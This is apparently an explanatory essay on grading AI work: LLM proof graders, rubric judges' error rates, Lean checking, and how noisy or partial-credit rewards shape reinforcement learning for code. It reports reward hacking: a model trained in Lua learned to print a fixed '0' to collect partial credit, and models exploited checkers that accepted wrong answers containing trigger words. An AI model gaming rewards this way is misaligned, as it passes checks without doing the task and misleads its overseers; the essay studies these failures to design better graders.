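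Ospanov and colleagues also had the model write a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7, then rate how fair each defence was, returning more often to the grades that looked most promising. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa to 0.63, from 0.46 with a majority vote using ProofGrader's instructions, but DeepSeek V4 Flash's kappa stayed at 0.66. The test used only six problems and didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

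#### Proofs at university level

Two models made different kinds of errors when grading the 888 proofs of Kong and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but caught only 38% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 79% of the valid proofs and caught 73% of the invalid ones. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as a real error. Most of the proofs came from a set filtered to remove easy cases, so these rates would probably be higher on an ordinary set.

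Models that wrote better proofs also tended to catch more invalid ones. But GPT-5.5 often missed errors in other proofs that it seldom made in its own, such as unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments. So a developer can't rely on a model's problem-solving score to choose a grader.

### Requiring several readings to agree

A grader that misses a flaw once may find it on another reading. A developer can therefore have the grader read each proof k times and accept it only if every reading accepts it. Suppose one reading finds a certain flaw with probability d. If the readings are independent, they all miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵏ, so the chance of catching it is:

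1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

Eight readings have a 94% chance of catching a flaw that one reading finds 30% of the time. False rejects grow in the same way. If one reading wrongly rejects a valid proof with probability f, at least one of k readings does so with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. A grader that wrongly rejects 5% of valid proofs in one reading would reject 34% of them in eight.

Kong and colleagues tried eight readings with a grader they had trained on about 2,000 expert assessments. The table compares their results with what independent readings would have produced.

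| | One reading | Eight readings, if independent | Eight readings, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs caught | 77.0% | 99.999% | 85.0% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | 19% | 79.4% |

The readings were far from independent, because the same model tends to miss the same flaws and object to the same valid proofs each time. Eight readings had about the same effect as one or two independent ones. Requiring agreement was still worthwhile here, because it caught about a third of the invalid proofs that a single reading missed and rejected only two percentage points more of the valid ones. But the test had only 94 proofs, so these changes amount to a handful of cases.

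Combining several grades helps little for the same reason. It reduces random variation between readings but leaves mistakes that recur in every reading. In Ma and colleagues' test, taking the median of five o3 grades lowered the average error from 0.98 to 0.93 points.

Using different models should make the readings more independent. MathArena's combined grades for USAMO 2026 were within one percentage point of the human-reviewed scores, even though two of the three models were much too lenient. In each case the combined score was equal to or slightly below the strictest model's. A developer running eight readings may therefore gain more by dividing them among several good graders than by repeating one.

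### Checking the grader's criticisms

A grader can reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. Kong and colleagues tested for this by comparing each model's explanation with the experts' notes. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but only 55% with an adequate explanation. A model that uses an inadequate explanation to revise its proof may change a sound step and leave the real error in place.

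DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system from the Chinese company DeepSeek, addresses this problem during training. Its grader, called a verifier, lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

A verifier rewarded only for matching the experts' scores could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof a 0 and inventing an error to justify it. A second check, called meta-verification, therefore examines whether the alleged problems really occur in the proof and whether they justify the score. Training applies conjunctive scoring to the verifier by multiplying the result of this check by the accuracy of the score, so a correct score with an invented reason earns little or nothing.

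The system also trains the proof-writing model to assess its own proofs. It rewards the model for both a good proof and an accurate assessment, which encourages the model to report flaws it can't repair.

Kong and colleagues later used a similar check to train their own grader. They rewarded one version for the right verdict alone, and another for the right verdict with an explanation that agreed with the experts' notes. The second version caught 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the first, and accepted about the same share of valid ones. Rewarding good explanations seems to have improved the verdicts too, although this result comes from the same 94 proofs. The check was easier than DeepSeek's because the experts had already written down the errors. The model that compared the explanations with those notes agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time.

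MathArena's team ran a later model, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, with DeepSeekMath-V2's procedure for writing, checking and revising proofs. They submitted the proofs to the official jury of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The proofs scored 86%, which would have placed the system among the top three human participants. The whole procedure can therefore produce proofs that independent experts accept, but the result doesn't show how much of the success came from checking the criticisms.

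### What a proof checker can and cannot settle

In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in a formal language. Each step may rest only on definitions, earlier steps and theorems that already have formal proofs. The proof checker therefore applies the all-or-nothing standard exactly and gives the same result every time.

The checker rejects a proof with a missing step, however stylish or confident the wording. The false proof that 2 = 1 fails at the division by a − b. To cancel a factor from both sides, the author must prove that the factor isn't zero, which is impossible here because a equals b. The checker also rejects the divisibility proof until its author proves that five cases are enough, and it rejects the version with 1,010 in place of 1,020, which an olympiad grader would give 6 points.

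A sound proof checker can't accept a proof of a false theorem, so a model gains nothing by inventing one. Invented proofs are hard to control when models write them in ordinary language. For a test called BrokenArXiv, MathArena's team altered statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it recognized the statement as false or admitted that it couldn't prove it. GPT-5.5 passed 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 38%, while most other models passed less than 20% of the time.

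Formal grading can still underestimate how much mathematics a model knows, because the model also has to write Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues found in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of problems from the Putnam competition. Goedel-Prover-V2, then the best openly available system for formal proofs, solved less than 19%. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 earned 98% on the written problems of USAMO 2026 but proved only 17% of the theorems in ArXivLean, a set of 41 research results that can each require thousands of lines of Lean. A failed formal proof may therefore mean that the idea is wrong, or only that the model failed to express it in Lean.

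The checker also can't verify that the formal theorem matches what its author meant. Suppose somebody translates the divisibility problem as "there is a whole number n for which n⁵ − n is divisible by 30". Setting n = 0 proves this statement, and the checker rightly accepts the proof. But anyone who takes this as confirmation of the original theorem has made a false accept.

Less obvious mistakes can come from Lean's definitions. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula that depends on a negative difference can change its meaning without an error message. Contradictory conditions are another danger. Any claim about all numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 5 is true, because there are no such numbers.

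*Beyond Benchmarks* describes two safeguards for ArXivLean. A language model translates each research result into Lean, and a human expert then checks the translation. When a model submits its proof, a program called Comparator checks that the model hasn't used Lean's syntax to change the meaning of the theorem.

In 2026, AI developers released several proofs of long-standing open problems together with Lean versions. The Lean versions greatly reduce the work of checking, since nobody has to follow every step to know that the formal theorem is true. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal theorem matches the original problem. This takes a minute for the divisibility problem, but a research theorem may rest on dozens of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could mean that the proof is valid but doesn't solve the original problem.

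## Measuring how the grader's own errors add up

Legal memos and research reports have no equivalent of a proof checker, so the usual grader is a judge, a language model that checks the work against each line of a rubric. Under strict grading, a judge's mistakes accumulate across criteria as a model's mistakes do over a long task, so a judge that is right about nearly every criterion can still give many documents the wrong grade.

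### From one criterion to sixty

Let f be the judge's false-reject rate, the chance that it rejects a criterion the work meets. Let a be its false-accept rate, the chance that it accepts a criterion the work misses. Suppose that errors on different criteria are independent. Perfect work passes only if the judge accepts all n criteria:

chance that perfect work passes = (1 − f)ⁿ

Work with one real defect passes if the judge overlooks the defect and accepts the other n − 1 criteria:

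chance that work with one defect passes = a × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹

The table gives both chances for a rubric with 60 criteria and a false-accept rate of 5%.

| False-reject rate | Perfect work passes | Work with one defect passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 55% | 2.8% |
| 3% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.2% |

With a false-reject rate of 1%, the judge rarely passes defective work, but it fails almost half of all perfect work. If half the documents are perfect and half have one defect, a pass is strong evidence that a document is perfect, because about 95% of the documents that pass are. A fail is weak evidence of a defect, because about 32% of the documents that fail are perfect.

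Adding up points separates more pairs of documents than strict grading does, but it also puts more of them in the wrong order. With the same judge, perfect work scores 59.4 points out of 60 on average and work with one defect scores 58.46, a difference of 0.94 points. The judge's random errors give the score of perfect work a standard deviation of 0.77 points, the square root of 60 × 0.01 × 0.99. If the judge scores one document of each kind, the perfect one scores higher about 69% of the time, the two tie 23% of the time, and the defective one scores higher about 8% of the time. Under strict grading, the perfect document scores higher 53% of the time and lower about 1% of the time, and the rest are ties.

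### Error rates of current judges

A published error rate may be either the share of all verdicts that are wrong or a conditional rate such as f or a. The two can differ greatly, and the formulas need the conditional rates.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) measured both. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten points, so that the correct verdict on every point was certain. Where an answer lacked a point, Zhu often inserted a sentence that made a different claim about the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable verdicts on 180 of the answers, and 4.7% of those verdicts were wrong. It accepted 10.4% of the missing points but rejected only 0.1% of the points present.

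The overall error rate was 4.7% because about 45% of the points were missing. On documents that meet 95% of their criteria, a judge with the same conditional error rates would get only about 0.6% of its verdicts wrong, even though it would still miss one defect in ten.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 judges on 2,458 human-labeled criteria. The judges checked research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents' work averaging 49,400 tokens. In the coding set, the agents had met 698 of the 843 criteria, so a judge that accepted everything would be right 83% of the time. The paper therefore uses balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that a judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects, which gives a judge that accepts everything a score of 50%.

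Balanced accuracy also gives the sum of the two conditional error rates:

f + a = 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy)

| Judge | Research reports | f + a | Coding records | f + a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 10.6% | 86.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 17.2% | 89.4% | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 21.2% | 83.0% | 34.0% |

The best judges did about as well as people. Single human labels averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding records against the final, agreed labels. This accuracy is still too low for a long, strict rubric unless nearly all the errors are false accepts. If Gemini's 10.6 points were split evenly between false accepts and false rejects, its false-reject rate on reports would be 5.3%, and a perfect report would pass a 60-criterion rubric about 4% of the time.

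Whether a judge is too strict or too lenient depends on both the judge and the material, so a developer can't assume that a judge that is lenient on one kind of work will be lenient on another. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on coding records, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements, but lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on coding records and strict on research reports.

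Even a carefully defined rate may need checking. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) defines the false-pass rate as the share of failed runs that a judge passes. It reports a fall from 17.3% with a generic judge to 11.5% with a rubric derived from runs with known outcomes. The two judges differed on three runs, which implies a denominator of about 52. The study had only 173 labelled runs from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, for training, validation and testing together, so 52 may be the whole test set rather than only the failed runs. In that case, if half of the test runs had failed, the false-pass rates among failed runs would be twice the published ones.

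### Two judges and 17 impossible criteria

Harvey's legal benchmark, LAB, uses two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each judge applies the all-pass rule separately, and the benchmark averages the two task pass rates, so a document that satisfies only one judge counts as half a passed task. The 120 tasks produce 240 verdicts, and the leading score of 27.08% on the Vals AI leaderboard corresponds to 65 passing verdicts out of 240.

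Averaging reduces the effect of chance, but a long rubric still gives judges many chances to fail a perfect document by mistake. If each judge wrongly rejected 1% of met criteria and every task had 60 of them, a model that wrote only perfect documents would score about 55%. The leader's 27% would then mean that nearly half of its documents were perfect.

The published scores limit how common false rejects can be. On average, the two judges rejected 3.7% of the leader's criteria, so false rejects can't exceed 3.7% of all their verdicts on its work. On research reports, Claude Sonnet 4.6's two error rates add up to about 21 points. If the sum is similar on legal documents, most of it must come from false accepts, and the judges are missing a substantial share of real defects. However, LAB's criteria may be easier to check, since many require a specific date, amount or clause.

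Some errors came from the grading software. Some tasks require a redline, a contract with visible insertions and deletions. Vals AI found that the software dropped these tracked changes when it read the submitted Word files, so the judges couldn't see the edits they were supposed to check. Adding a second judge doesn't protect against this fault, because both judges read the same incomplete text.

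Harvey also replaced one source document that didn't match its task and removed the 17 criteria that no answer could satisfy. A judge is right to mark an impossible criterion as unmet, but this fails every answer to that task. Before the criteria were removed, the highest possible score was 86% if they were in 17 different tasks, and 99% if they were all in one.

A judge's average error rate doesn't determine how often perfect work passes, because that also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that each task has 60 criteria, all of which must be met, and that the judge wrongly rejects one met criterion in 60. If the errors fall at random, perfect work passes 36% of the time. If they all fall on one faulty criterion in every task, perfect work never passes. If the judge rejects every criterion in one task out of 60 and makes no other errors, perfect work passes 98% of the time.

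Faulty criteria are common before screening. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria they took from existing benchmarks because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. One required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date or source. If 6% of criteria were faulty and spread randomly across tasks with 60 criteria each, only about 2% of tasks would have no faulty criteria. An answer can still pass an ambiguous criterion, but the verdict then depends more on how the judge reads the criterion than on the quality of the work.

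### How a noisy grade affects training

In training, the grade for the whole output is the reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how errors in a pass-or-fail reward affect GRPO. In their model the direction of learning depends on one number, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = chance that a right answer passes − chance that a wrong answer passes

If J is positive, right answers get more reward on average than wrong ones, so they become more common. If J is zero, the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the model drifts. If J is negative, training makes wrong answers more common. A smaller positive J slows learning, and at J = 0.5 training needs roughly twice as many steps as at J = 1. The delay also depends on how often the model is already right, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores.

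For the judge with a 1% false-reject rate and a 5% false-accept rate, J on a single criterion is 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94. For a strict pass on 60 criteria, with work that has one defect as the wrong answer, J is 0.547 − 0.028 = 0.52. The general formula is:

J for a strict pass = (1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ × (1 − f − a)

The first factor is the loss from checking many criteria, and the second is the judge's J on one criterion. In this example, nearly all the loss comes from the length of the rubric. Training would take about twice as long as with a perfect judge. At a false-reject rate of 3%, J would fall to 0.15 and training would take six or seven times as long as with a perfect judge.

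Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the unit test results as correct and randomly flipped some of the rewards. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps.

| J | False-accept rate | False-reject rate | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
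| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The results fit the theory on the direction of learning. At the same J, false accepts did more harm than false rejects, which is reassuring for strict grading because nearly all its errors are false rejects. The experiment can't show whether more training would have let the noisy runs catch up. In theory it should, unless the training method penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. With that penalty, a lower J also means a lower final accuracy.

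#### The pattern of the errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) show in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that J alone doesn't determine the result. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each, and the reward was the share of tests passed. They flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns. The table gives the best score each version reached on new problems.

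| What the noise flipped | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| All results for a whole group of programs | 0.891 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 |
| Single results | 0.854 |

Flipping the results of a whole group reverses every comparison in it. With 10% noise, this happens to one group in ten, and updates from the other nine are unaffected. Flipping the results of individual programs mixes up right and wrong programs within a group, and this affects many more updates. A judge that reads each document separately makes random errors of this second, more harmful kind. Most settings in this comparison of noise types were run only once or twice.

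Whole-group noise of up to 20% lowered the average late score by less than one point, although given the uncertainty, the loss could be more than four points. Noise of 30% lowered it by about two points, and performance fell sharply at 40%. Other models are less robust. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was still 0.4 and the theory therefore predicts only slower learning.

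#### Errors that repeat

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so their injected noise doesn't represent a judge that consistently makes the same mistakes. They came closer to this by replacing the test suite with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 0.871, not far below the 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Each judge had only one run, and the two differed in more than accuracy, but random errors wouldn't normally make the judge's scores rise while the model's performance fell.

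Suppose that a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers. If it accepts them at random, no style of wrong answer is rewarded more often than another, and the rate stays at 5% however the model changes. Now suppose that it accepts only the wrong answers that open with a certain phrase, and that 5% of them do at first. An audit before training would find the same 5% rate. But training rewards the phrase and makes it more common, so the false-accept rate can climb towards 100%. With a false-reject rate of 1%, J would then fall from 0.94 to slightly below zero.

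Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which a checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". After training, the model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When the trigger was instead the opening "Certainly", the success rate levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause this kind of harm, because the model gained too little from using it. The experiment with leaky test suites suggests that a persistent error is also less dangerous if the model can't produce more of the answers that benefit from it.

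Persistent false rejects do harm by removing the training signal. If a strict rubric contains an impossible criterion, every answer in the group scores zero, J is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Under additive scoring, every answer loses the same number of points for that criterion, so the loss cancels out when GRPO compares them. Additive scoring therefore protects against impossible criteria, but not against random errors.

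### What better judging costs

#### Labelling criteria by hand

The direct way to find f and a is to have experts label a sample of criteria and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. This took Peng and colleagues about 500 hours of skilled work, which they value at $24,500, or about 12 minutes and $10 per criterion.

Measuring low error rates takes large samples. A judge that makes no false rejects on 300 met criteria could still have a false-reject rate of 1%. At that rate, it would fail almost half of perfect work on a rubric of 60 criteria. Those 300 labels would cost about $3,000. Estimating the false-accept rate from ordinary work can cost far more, because good documents contain few defects. If 4% of criteria are unmet, finding 300 of them takes about 7,500 labels, or $75,000. Planting defects in good documents is cheaper, though planted defects may be easier or harder for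 a judge to detect than natural ones.

Labels are most useful when they identify the checklist lines that produce the most errors. In Zhu's test, 5 of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors. The judge was wrong on more than a third of its verdicts on those five lines and on about 3.5% of the rest, so rewriting a few lines could remove a large share of the errors.

Statistics that need no labels can't replace this work. One popular statistic, internal consistency, measures how much a checklist's items agree about which answers are better. Zhu calculated it as 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from the correct ones, so it gave no sign of the judge's errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

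#### Judging the rejections again

When work meets most of its criteria, a sizable share of even a good judge's rejections are wrong. Suppose documents meet 96% of their criteria and the judge has the error rates of the worked example. Out of 10,000 criteria, the judge wrongly rejects 96 and rightly rejects 380, so about one rejection in five is false. An evaluator can send only the rejected criteria to a second judge and count as met any that it accepts. This takes two or three extra verdicts per document, instead of the 60 needed to recheck every criterion. The second check is most useful for documents with one or two rejections, where those verdicts decide the grade.

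The table shows the effect on the worked example if the second judge has the same error rates as the first.

| Procedure | Perfect work passes | Work with one defect passes | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 55% | 2.8% | 0.52 |
| Second judge reviews rejections, independent errors | 99% | 9.7% | 0.90 |
| Second judge reviews rejections but repeats half of the first judge's errors | 74% | 5.6% | 0.68 |
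| Both judges must accept every criterion | 30% | 0.1% | 0.30 |

Accepting a document when either judge passes it also raises the false-accept rate, because only one judge has to miss a real defect. A firm that plans to use passing documents without checking them may prefer to require both judges to pass each one, even though most perfect work would then fail. The firm would put any defective document that passed into use, but it could often resolve a false reject with just another attempt.

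As with repeated readings of a proof, the second judge should be a different model. Peng and colleagues found that asking the same judge again helped for the first three to five votes and hardly at all after that. The three leading judges' errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding records. But if judges each erred independently on 7% of verdicts, their errors would overlap by about 4%, so even different models share some weaknesses.

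Judging several criteria in one request uses fewer tokens but can undo these gains. Checking 60 criteria one at a time means reading the work 60 times, or about three million tokens for an average coding record. When Peng and colleagues put four or five coding criteria into one request, every judge they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. The loss on research reports was small.

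Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, cut costs in training by judging only the criteria they expected to reveal most about an answer's quality. With half the criteria, the trained model scored within 0.1 points of one trained by the ordinary method with the full rubric. A strict grader can't pass an answer this way, because the answer could have a fatal defect under a criterion the grader skipped. It can save money only by stopping once it has confirmed a failure.

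#### Weighting the judges

If the judges' error rates are known, a careful judge's verdict can count for more than a careless one's. The calculation starts from the odds that a criterion is met and multiplies them by a factor for each verdict:

factor for an acceptance = (1 − f) ÷ a

factor for a rejection = f ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose 96% of criteria are met, so the odds that a given criterion is met are 24 to 1. One judge, which wrongly rejects 1% of met criteria and wrongly accepts 5% of unmet ones, rejects the criterion. A weaker judge, for which those rates are 5% and 20%, accepts it. The odds become 24 × (0.01 ÷ 0.95) × (0.95 ÷ 0.20), or about 1.2 to 1. The criterion is slightly more likely to be met than not, even though the better judge rejected it. Because the odds are so close to even, a person should review the case.

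*CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives this kind of weighted vote for deciding whether judges can apply a criterion consistently, but doesn't test it. The vote requires gold labels for every judge, and each extra judge requires another full grading. It also assumes that the judges err independently. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried only about as much information as two independent ones. With judges like these, the formula would make the result look far more certain than it is.

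#### Removing faulty criteria

An evaluator can also look for criteria on which judges keep disagreeing. Chen and colleagues count how often all the judges give the same verdict on a criterion and estimate its reliability:

estimated reliability = (1 + outputs on which all judges agree) ÷ (2 + outputs judged)

A criterion with agreement on nine outputs out of ten scores 10/12, or 0.83. On one benchmark, removing criteria that scored below a threshold raised agreement between judges and human experts from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.74.

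A stricter rule, which keeps a criterion only if all judges agree on every output, would discard mostly good criteria. If three judges grade ten outputs and each judge errs 5% of the time, a sound criterion has only a 21% chance of being kept.

Measuring agreement between judges can't reveal an impossible criterion, because every competent judge will mark it as unmet every time. An evaluator can look for such criteria by listing the ones that no model has ever met. Vals AI has results for 44 models on LAB, so an expert should review any criterion that all of them fail. It may be impossible, or it may be the hardest genuine requirement in the task. Deleting a genuine requirement would let defective work pass, so the expert should try to answer the task before deleting a criterion, and should rewrite the criterion if only its wording is at fault.

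## Choosing between full and partial credit when training on code

A developer who trains a model to write programs can reward only those that pass every test, or give partial credit for passing some of them. Partial credit is easy to assign with a test suite because a computer counts the passes, whereas a rubric requires a judge. The strict reward matches what users need, but the model learns nothing from a group of programs that all fail, which happens often. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on contest problems with a strict reward, and every program got the same score in 60% to 70% of groups. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from in many of these groups, but it also changes the goal of training.

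### How partial credit changes the goal

Suppose one model writes a perfect program 30% of the time and otherwise writes one that fails every test. A second model always writes a program that passes 80% of the tests, but never all of them. Under a strict reward, the first model averages 0.3 and the second 0. Under a pass-rate reward, the first still averages 0.3, but the second 0.8. A user who can run the tests would get a working program from the first model after about three attempts, but would never get one from the second.

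The same thing can happen inside a single model. Suppose it uses each of these approaches half the time. The average pass-rate reward is then 0.55, so the second approach scores 0.25 above the average and the first scores 0.25 below it. Training makes the second approach more common, so the model writes fewer perfect programs. Under a strict reward, the average is 0.15 and training makes the first approach more common.

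One compromise is to give 1 point for a full pass and add the pass rate multiplied by a small weight w. Suppose one policy passes every test 30% of the time and otherwise passes none, while a second passes 80% of the tests on average but never all of them. The first averages 0.3 × (1 + w) and the second 0.8 × w, so the first scores higher as long as w is below 0.6. If the first policy succeeded only 10% of the time, w would have to be below about 0.14. On harder problems, where full passes are rarer, a developer can therefore add less partial credit before training favours programs that never work.

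### A controlled comparison

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared the two rewards while keeping all other settings the same. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench. Each run had 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem. They trained all three models with GRPO and one also with RLOO, which compares each program's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

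They measured success on 403 new problems with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes every test. To estimate it, they had the model write n programs for a problem and counted the number c that passed:

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c failed programs ÷ ways to choose k of all n programs)

If 5 of 20 programs pass, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 1,365/4,845, or 72%. Pass@1 measures how reliable a single attempt is, while pass@16 comes closer to measuring how many problems the model can solve at all.

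| Model and method | Pass@1, strict reward | Pass@1, pass-rate reward | Pass@16, strict reward | Pass@16, pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

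In the first setup, the model learned faster at the start with the pass-rate reward, but this lead had almost disappeared by the end. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suspect that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies differences between partly correct programs when few programs pass every test.

The pass-rate reward lowered pass@16 by about two points in all four comparisons. That is only about eight problems, and the comparisons shared the same test problems, so their results aren't independent. Still, they give no reason to think that partial credit helped the models solve a wider range of problems. In the first setup, the runs with the two rewards solved nearly the same training problems. Both solved 2,650 at least once, neither solved 774, and they differed on 97.

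Two variations did no better. Giving harder tests more weight produced a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Using the pass-rate reward for the first 256 updates and the strict reward for the rest produced 40.6% and 57.8%, almost identical to the results with the strict reward alone.

### Why the extra signal did not help

The pass-rate reward provided plenty of signal. Among groups with any difference in scores, 77.5% had at least three different scores. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the signal pushed the model in the right direction.

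They took an early version of the model from a pass-rate run and chose 392 problems on which each of its 16 programs failed at least one test. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct program for each problem. They then made one small update based on the 16 failed programs, which hardly changed the likelihood of the correct program. When they added a reworded copy of the correct program to the group, the update made the original clearly more likely under either reward.

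Testing the failed programs one at a time explained the weak result. Some programs in the same group pushed the model towards the correct program and others pushed it away, so their effects largely cancelled out.

One problem asks for a program that replaces each number in a grid with the product of all the others, keeping only the remainder after division by 12,345. A brute-force program that divided enormous numbers passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. Another program, which used a better method but contained a logical error, passed fewer tests. A reward based on the share of tests passed reinforces the brute-force method, which can't lead to a full solution, and discourages the program that needs only a small fix.

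DeepSeek-R1 compared every failed program with the correct one. It classed a program as helpful if a small change could fix it, and as harmful if it used a different basic method, was tailored to the tests or was too slow. Both kinds appeared in 318 of the 392 groups. In 116 of those (36.5%), the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one. In 225 of all 392 groups (57.4%), training would have reinforced at least one harmful program while discouraging at least one helpful one.

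These percentages depend on a language model's judgement and on a single correct program per problem, so a program that nearly worked by another valid method could count as harmful. The test also covers only one update, and small effects might build up over hundreds of updates. But the explanation fits the flat results of the full training runs.

Another form of leniency had a similar outcome. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) gave full reward to programs that passed every test with an input below a certain length, so a slow program could succeed. On hard problems, looser limits led to more programs that ran out of time or memory, and stricter limits led to more wrong answers. The share of problems solved stayed nearly the same.

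### Credit for code that only runs

Partial credit does more damage when a model can earn it without working on the problem. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to solve contest problems in Lua, a less common programming language. In one experiment, a program earned 1 point for passing every test and 0.2 points for running without an error but printing a wrong answer. The model learned to collect the 0.2 points, often by announcing a "draft" answer and then writing a program that only printed a fixed string such as "0".

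Suppose that a program earns 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for printing a wrong answer and 0 for crashing. If a serious attempt passes every test 5% of the time, prints a wrong answer 45% of the time and crashes 50% of the time, it earns 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.14 on average, while printing "0" always earns 0.2.

Two runs with this partial credit solved 13.3% and 15.6% of a set of new contest problems, compared with 24.8% for the model given credit only for full passes. On a Lua version of LiveCodeBench, they solved 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. The Lua gap is less convincing, because two other runs that gave credit only for full passes, with the same group size and sampling temperature, solved 19.9% and 21.6%.

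Reducing the credit to 0.02 might not have prevented this, because GRPO magnifies small differences within a group. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that the size of the credit cancels out in a group with no successes if the credit is the main source of differences between scores.

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, give such programs even more credit, in stages:

- 0.2 for valid Python
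- 0.4 for running without an error
- 0.6 for printing anything
- 0.6 plus 0.4 times the share of tests passed, for programs that pass at least one test

They chose these stages because about a quarter of the failed programs in their earlier benchmark printed nothing, sometimes because of a single missing line. The score from these stages makes up 60% of the total reward, and a security scan makes up the rest. A harmless program that prints "0" and passes no tests scores 0.6 on the stages and full marks on the scan, so its total reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76. A perfect program earns only 0.24 more.

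Their pilot study doesn't show whether the stages help, because it used 20 problems and had no comparison run with a strict reward. The best version wrote valid Python for 60% of the problems, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one problem. The published formula would give it an average reward of at least 0.47, but the reported average is 0.41, so the evaluation probably used a different score.

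### Partial credit that follows real progress

Most tests in a typical suite are easy, which is one reason a plain pass rate can be misleading. Wang and colleagues measured this on TACO, a collection of contest problems. For 53% of the problems, Qwen3-8B already passed more than 90% of the tests at least 80% of the time. A program can therefore beat its group's average by passing a few more easy tests, while progress on the hard ones barely affects its score.

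Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight:

weight = e^(−α × pass rate) ÷ number of tests with a similar pass rate

The pass rate is the share of the group's programs that pass this test, and α sets how strongly the weights favour rarely passed tests. The division stops many easy tests from outweighing a few hard ones. VeRPO uses a smoothed count for this and recalculates the weights during training.

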